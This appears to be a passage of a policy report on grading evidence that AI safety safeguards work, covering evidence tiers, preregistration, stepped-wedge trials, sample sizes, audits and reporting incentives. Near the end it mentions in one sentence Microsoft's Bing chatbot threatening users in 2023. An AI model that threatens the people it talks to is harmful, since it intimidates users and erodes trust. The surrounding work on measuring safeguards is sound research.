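| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
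| The practice exists | The company says so | An outsider has seen the code or internal documents | An outsider has seen it running in the product |
| It runs as described | The company says so | The company publishes figures from its logs | An outsider has checked a random sample of the logs |
| It makes a difference in tests | A result with no comparison | The same tests with and without the practice, planned in advance | Outsiders get a similar result with their own tests, after studying how the practice works |
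| It reduces harm | Incidents fell after the company adopted it | A randomised trial in real use | Somebody else repeats the trial on a later version and finds a similar effect |

Larkfield's short entry would get "weak" for every claim except the one about tests, for which it offers no evidence. If the auditor also saw the checker running, the long entry might get "strong" for the first two claims. It might get "moderate" for reducing harm, but it would still have no grade for tests, because nobody has tried to trick the checker. Buyers would have reason to be fairly confident in the checker if they were worried about accidents, but not if they were worried about hackers.

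The catalogue should show the direction of the effect next to the grade, which SAMHSA's "Ineffective" rating did not do. Strong evidence that a filter does nothing is valuable, and readers should be able to tell it apart from a lack of evidence.

Outside checks can provide very different levels of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by it. The paper describes the lowest level as the best of current practice and says the top two aren't feasible yet. Larkfield's auditor would have to state who chose the 200 accounts and whether Larkfield could have edited the logs.

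### Announcing the test in advance

Larkfield filed its plan before the trial began, naming the outcome, the number of accounts and the calculation it would use. Without this preregistration, it could have reported whichever of a dozen measures had improved.

Medicine has more experience with this. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 per cent) published later. All of the later trials had registered with the public database ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing their results, and none of the earlier ones had.

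Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have picked their main outcome after seeing the data, nearly half the trials might have looked like successes, a rate not far below the earlier one.

This suggests that registration caused the drop but doesn't prove it. Every trial in the later group had registered, so there were no unregistered trials from the same years to compare them with. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot show cause.

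Some researchers may also have declared their main outcome only when their trial was well under way, too late for registration to restrain them. A trial counted as registered if it had registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before 2000.

The earlier trials also used more proxies, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. One of the 17 successes was a trial in which the diet drug combination fen-phen helped people lose weight. In 1997 the maker withdrew one of the two drugs because of evidence that it damaged heart valves. But proxies can't explain most of the drop, because 7 of the 14 earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events also found a benefit.

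Preregistration is worth requiring even if it explains only part of the change, because it takes a company little effort and lets readers count the missing results.

AI researchers can do this, though *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* notes that machine learning conferences don't require it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a model's safety scores depend on its *scaffold*, the software around it that organises its work. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before collecting data and published a list of the changes they later had to make. They ran six models on four safety benchmarks in four set-ups, keeping the questions and model settings the same.

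### Deciding by lot who gets the safeguard first

Companies often introduce a new feature to a few customers at a time. If they choose the order at random, they can turn the rollout into a trial with little extra work. Medical researchers call this a *stepped wedge* trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) explains that everyone receives the treatment by the end, which makes the design useful when researchers expect the treatment to do more good than harm or can't deliver it to everyone at once.

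The table shows an invented example in which a company turns on a filter for three groups of customers, one month apart. The figures are incidents per 10,000 tasks.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 8 (filter on) | 6 (filter on) | 5 (filter on) |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 6 (filter on) | 5 (filter on) |
| Group C | 20 | 16 | 12 | 5 (filter on) |

Incidents in group A fell by three quarters between January and April, but they were also falling among customers who didn't have the filter yet. In February, group A had half as many incidents as the other groups, and in March groups A and B had half as many as group C. The filter therefore halved the rate, and something else caused the rest of the fall. A company with only group A's figures would probably credit the filter with the whole fall. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge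 trial* calls comparisons within the same month "vertical" and notes that they keep the benefit of randomisation. A real trial would need many more groups than three, so that one unusual customer couldn't distort the result.

Attackers can spoil such a trial by switching groups. If the filter blocks someone in group A, they may open a new account that lands in group C. Incidents in group C then rise, and the filter looks better than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses similar problems in trials that give only some people access to AI. Its advice includes choosing groups that have little contact with each other and keeping the same version of the model throughout. The company should also track its total number of incidents, which won't fall if attackers have only switched groups.

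Some safeguards, such as a filter against biological weapons, are too important for a company to withhold from half its users for the sake of a trial. *Five questions* argues that researchers have no ethical reason to delay a treatment they already know works just to measure its effect. Introducing a safeguard in random order is easier to justify when the company would have to introduce it in stages anyway.

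Such a filter needs closed tests instead, where the organisers can run the same attack on a model with and without the filter. Education researchers can't make this comparison, because a pupil can't both take a course and not take it. But human attackers learn as they go, so the organisers should assign each of them at random to only one of the two versions.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with too few cases will usually miss a real improvement. Researchers commonly set the statistical significance threshold at 5 per cent and plan for 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as they expect.

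*Statistical primer* gives a formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄. The number of cases needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If a safeguard cuts incidents from 2 per cent of tasks to 1 per cent, the average rate is 0.015. The terms in square brackets add up to 0.337 + 0.144, or 0.481. Squaring that and dividing by 0.01² gives about 2,300 tasks in each group.

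The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a stricter level of 0.5 per cent for new claims, which requires about 70 per cent more cases.

| What the safeguard achieves | Cases per group, 5% level | Cases per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Successful test attacks fall from 20% to 10% | 200 | 340 |
| Incidents fall from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| Incidents fall from 20 per million to 10 per million | 2.4 million | 4.0 million |

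These figures assume that the cases are independent. Two hundred attacks that use the same trick with different wording may be little more informative than one. Larkfield likewise took only one task from each account, because a customer with messy files might have had ten incidents in a month.

A large AI company can find 4,600 tasks quickly, but a catalogue that compares companies will never have enough companies. Suppose 2 per cent of companies without a safeguard have a serious incident each year, and 1 per cent of companies with it do. If 25 companies have the safeguard and 25 don't, there is a 47 per cent chance that none of the 50 has an incident. With 50 in each group, that chance is still 22 per cent. Twenty-five companies per group would be enough only if the safeguard cut the share of companies with an incident from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent.

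The number of companies limits what researchers can learn by comparing incident rates, even though each rate may come from millions of conversations. Suppose the companies average 4 incidents per million uses, with a standard deviation of 3. To detect a safeguard that cuts the average by a quarter, researchers would need about 140 companies with it and 140 without. The OECD had 35 reports under version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework. Even with 280 companies, the more careful ones might be the ones that adopted the safeguard, so the safeguard might not be the reason for their lower incident rates.

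A catalogue should therefore collect comparisons that companies have made within their own products. Ten such comparisons of the same kind of safeguard would be far more informative than descriptions from a hundred companies.

### Why a company would send in bad results

If its rivals keep writing "robust safeguards", Larkfield would be foolish to admit that its checker crashed unless honesty helps the company or at least does it no harm.

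Confidentiality encourages reporting, as it did for pilots, who reported their mistakes to NASA but not to the regulator that could fine them. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest removing companies' names from some reports before sharing them with other developers, but not with trusted government bodies. They concede that readers may still guess who sent a report, and with so few leading developers, this would happen often. The catalogue could publish pooled results instead of individual reports, such as "five companies tested this kind of filter, and two found no effect".

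Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, also suggest that developers should receive information only if they contribute some. This rule would give companies a reason to join, but it should not cover the whole catalogue. A hospital that buys AI systems has no tests to contribute but still needs the grades. The catalogue could publish the grades and share detailed accounts of failures only with contributors and trusted researchers.

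Confidentiality also makes lying easier, so the catalogue needs random audits. If auditors check one entry in ten each year, a false entry has a 10 per cent chance of being caught in any year and a 41 per cent chance over five years. To deter lying within a single year, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the company gains from the false entry. Removal from a list is unlikely to be that large a loss. Losing a government contract might be, as losing insurance cover was for the manufacturer that gave Travelers a wrong answer about its logins. Auditors need oversight too, so Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and propose a non-profit body that could withdraw their accreditation.

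Government purchasing is probably the strongest incentive that doesn't require a new law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. Brundage and colleagues want governments to go further and require audits, especially for health and defence. But if buyers award points for large effects, companies will run many small tests and submit the best one. It would be safer to award points for registering tests, reporting every result on time and opening the logs to auditors. Buyers can still use the results to choose a product that works.

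Companies' lawyers may be the hardest people to persuade. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court. Kolt and colleagues propose *safe harbours*, rules that protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports. Such a rule should protect the report but not the conduct it describes. For example, a court could refuse to accept Larkfield's entry as evidence, but a customer who lost files could still sue using the company's logs and emails. The rule should not protect false entries.

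A voluntary catalogue can also require companies that join to report failures. A company that registers a test would have to publish the result within, say, 90 days, or the catalogue would list the result as overdue. Only a law can require reports from companies that never join. Bengio and colleagues describe early rules that cover incident reporting, including a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but say it is too early to assess their effects in detail.

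Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose bad results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Lawmakers who impose such a duty should therefore also require a minimum amount of testing.

### Participation, secrecy and speed

Some companies would refuse to fill in such a long form, and nobody should expect a school in South Korea to run a randomised trial. The catalogue could still accept short descriptions and mark them as ungraded, much as the US greenhouse gas registry eventually let companies report a reduction without registering it.

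Low participation would also be less of a problem than it is for the Hiroshima reports. If only six companies ran trials, they would probably be unusually careful ones. But each would be comparing its own customers with each other, so its carefulness couldn't explain the difference between them. Readers still wouldn't know whether the safeguard works as well at a careless company, where nobody restarts the checker when it crashes.

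The risk of leaking secrets is more serious, and some of the proposed fields would make it worse. Larkfield can safely disclose that 36 per cent of its tasks have no checker, because the checker is there to prevent accidents rather than attacks. If a company disclosed the same about a filter against biological weapons, it would show attackers where the filter is missing. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then contributes a statement to the report. Readers would have to trust the institute, but they would know that someone outside the company had seen the details.

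Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding results, because a company can usually report how much a filter reduced successful attacks without explaining how it built the filter.

Critics could also object that the results will arrive after the company has replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Larkfield's entry does this in its date field.

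Checking and reviewing results usually takes longer than collecting the data. If Larkfield's agents handled 100,000 tasks a day, they would complete 4,800 in a little over an hour, though customers might take weeks to notice a missing file. The What Works Clearinghouse has needed up to three years for its most comprehensive products. The catalogue could publish a company's result at once, mark it as unchecked and raise the grade later, perhaps after embedded evaluators had checked it. Some clearinghouses are also trying to speed up. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that Blueprints is working towards living reviews like those proposed for the What Works Clearinghouse.

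The company could also file one plan and run the same test on every new version. The results would help readers judge the next version before anyone has tested it.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Regulators will still have to make decisions about safeguards that nobody has tested. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. Casper and colleagues replied in 2025 that waiting for evidence can stop it from appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

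Casper and colleagues distinguish between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring records. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they credited the EU with nine of these in full, and the United States and the UK with one each.

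The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. A duty to report incidents is hardly "highly committal", and in 2025 members of Bommasani's group themselves recommended more disclosure, monitoring for harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They disagree mainly about stronger rules, such as banning a kind of model until its developer proves it safe.

Casper and colleagues are probably right about the order in which to act, but they take the burden on developers too lightly. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is plausible for registering a model but much less so for commissioning an outside assessment. They argue that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding work, but that doesn't reduce the burden on a smaller company that hasn't. Reporting rules are also safety practices, and nobody yet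 knows how much harm they prevent.

If the catalogue existed, regulators would have to avoid treating untested safeguards as ineffective. A cheap filter against a catastrophic harm may be worth requiring based on attack tests and technical reasoning alone, because catastrophes are too rare for a trial to measure the filter's effect. For more common harms, a regulator could require a promising safeguard for two years and let the rule lapse unless trials showed a benefit. The end date would make it harder for a useless measure to become entrenched. The rule would also have to require testing, because otherwise a company that disliked the safeguard could end the requirement by never running the trial.
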